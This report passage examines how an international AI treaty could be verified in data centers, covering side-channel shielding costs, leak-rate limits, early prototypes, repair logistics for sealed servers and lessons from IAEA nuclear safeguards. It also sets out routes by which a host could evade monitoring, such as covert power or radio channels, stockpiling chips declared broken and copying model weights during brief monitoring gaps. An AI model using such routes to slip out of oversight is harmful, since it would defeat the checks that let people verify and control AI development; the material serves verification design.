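A host that cannot send data through a tapped cable might try another physical route, such as radio signals or the building's power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveyed such routes and ways to block them. It was based on three weeks of research and did not include a prototype.

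It concludes that in a guarded building, metal enclosures, electrical filters, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections could together limit hidden communication to a few thousand bits per second. The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. MIRI was least sure about the power filters, which are probably the largest expense and that manufacturers now make mostly by hand.

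The protective equipment for 100,000 GPUs would cost $6 million to $26 million, excluding guards and inspections. An inspection that took apart ten racks and left them unusable would cost another $40 million, and MIRI was not sure that even this would find hardware hidden by a determined state.

Allowing a small leak makes the defenses much cheaper, but whether it is safe depends on what the host wants to send. At 5,000 bits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about three and a half years. The same connection could carry 54 megabytes a day, or tens of thousands of pages of plain text. The limit would therefore prevent the host from moving a large model, but not from running a forbidden computation and sending out the answer. Cankaya and colleagues recognized this problem and wrote that inspectors would need other evidence of how the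 host had used its chips.

### Prototypes and tests so far

Cankaya and colleagues tested part of their gateway in a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, about 2,600 times as much. They noted that researchers at Rice University had already built a device that cleans up the packaging and timing of network traffic at that speed, but it is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and Cankaya thought a treaty would need something simpler and harder to tamper with.

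The prospects for exact replay are better. Cankaya reported reproducing the rounding errors of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, in software without needing the same type of chip. The software was a proof of concept and not designed for speed. If the method works for larger models, it would remove most of the leak through their answers.

Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. Cankaya described a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used data on power, temperature and memory use to classify a computer's activity as training a model or running a finished one. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped.

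These projects tested individual parts, mostly to find out whether they work at all. None red-teamed a complete monitoring system in a working data center.

### Opening the box for repairs

Inspectors can leave a cask of spent fuel shut for decades, but servers break down. Avellar and Grunewald's replacement rate of 0.45% a year would mean

100,000 × 0.0045 = 450

replaced GPUs a year in a data center with 100,000, and 450 openings if staff opened an enclosure for each.

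The rate comes from *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which used two and a half years of data. In that time, staff would have replaced only about 12 of the 1,056 GPUs used to calculate it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.23% to 0.8%, which would mean 230 to 800 openings. These figures exclude repairs to fans, power supplies and cables.

Cankaya and colleagues instead used data on interruptions to the training of Meta's Llama 3 model, where an unexpected failure stopped work about once every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have about 48 interruptions a day. An interruption doesn't necessarily require anyone to open a server, but if one in ten did, there would be about 1,750 openings a year.

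Larger enclosures expose more hardware during each repair and need to be opened more often. Staff would open about 3.5% of enclosures at least once a year to replace a GPU if each held eight GPUs, and 28% if each held a rack of 72.

An inspector could attend all the repairs without much disruption if staff saved them for one day a week. Staff would replace about nine GPUs each time. A broken GPU would wait three or four days on average, and even if it put a whole rack out of action, the data center would lose only about 0.3% of its capacity. The inspector would watch the work, close the enclosure and take a new reference reading of its seal.

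The inspector would also have to account for the chips removed from the data center. A host could declare working chips broken and collect them in another building. At 450 a year, it would have 2,250 after five years, enough for the kind of large-scale work that Baker and colleagues want to monitor. The inspector could prevent this by testing the removed chips or watching staff destroy them.

Another option, which Petrie and Aarne considered, is to include spare chips and never open the enclosure. At the 0.45% rate, a rack of 72 GPUs has only about a 20% chance of lasting five years without losing a GPU. With four spares, the chance of still having 72 working GPUs rises to about 97%. But four spares add 5.6% to the number of chips, well above the 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne hoped the whole system would cost.

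Microsoft's Project Natick provides some evidence that sealed computers can last. The company kept servers in a closed underwater capsule for two years. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate at comparable centers on land. This may be because the capsule contained nitrogen and had no staff to bump into servers or pull out cables. The same paper warns that failures would add up over a longer period because nobody could make repairs. Natick's servers also date from before 2020 and gave off much less heat than current AI chips.

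### From nuclear stores to data centers

| | Store of spent fuel | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Access for staff | Rarely necessary once a cask is closed | Hundreds of repairs a year for 100,000 GPUs |
| Holes in the enclosure | None needed | Cooling, power and data cables |
| Power and network links | Often unavailable at the container | Available everywhere, but under the host's control |
| Radiation | Damages equipment and limits inspectors' time | None |
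| What the host might take | Material, which is then missing | A copy, which leaves the original in place |
| After a gap in the record | Inspectors can measure the material again | Inspectors can recount the chips, but not the copies |

Several problems that have occupied the IAEA for decades hardly arise in a data center. A camera can record continuously and send its pictures over a fast network, instead of taking one every few minutes to save battery power. Monitoring equipment would still need its own batteries. There is no radiation to darken optical fibers or limit how long inspectors can spend beside a seal.

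The number of items is a bigger problem. A data center with 100,000 GPUs, eight per server, has 12,500 servers. Checking a seal on every server once a year would take more than 40% as many checks as the IAEA makes worldwide. Sealing racks of 72 GPUs instead would reduce the number of seals to about 1,400.

Even a perfect seal would establish less in a data center than in a nuclear storage site. If the seal on a cask of spent fuel is intact, the fuel should still be inside, which is what inspectors want to know. An intact seal on a server shows that nobody has replaced its chips or attached anything to them, but not what the chips computed, because programs and data enter and leave through the cables while the box stays shut. Enclosures would therefore mainly protect the taps, sensors and processors that collect information about the computation.

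Copying is the hardest problem to solve with methods from nuclear verification. The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, are a computer file. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a one-terabyte file in 80 seconds, so if monitoring fails for that long, the host may have made a copy. The IAEA could recover much of its knowledge of Iran's uranium by weighing and sampling what is left, but inspectors cannot tell whether a model was copied by examining the original, because copying does not change it.

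Inspectors could check that a particular machine no longer holds a copy. Cankaya described filling its memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces, which the machine can return promptly only if it has kept all the data. He estimated that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of servers and several hours for its drives. The method cannot rule out a copy on a machine the inspectors have never seen.

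Seals, taps and cameras in declared data centers would not detect machines in an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald noted that the IAEA's early focus on checking individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before 1991. To find a hidden data center, the inspecting party would need other evidence, such as chip sales records, satellite images, intelligence or a whistleblower.
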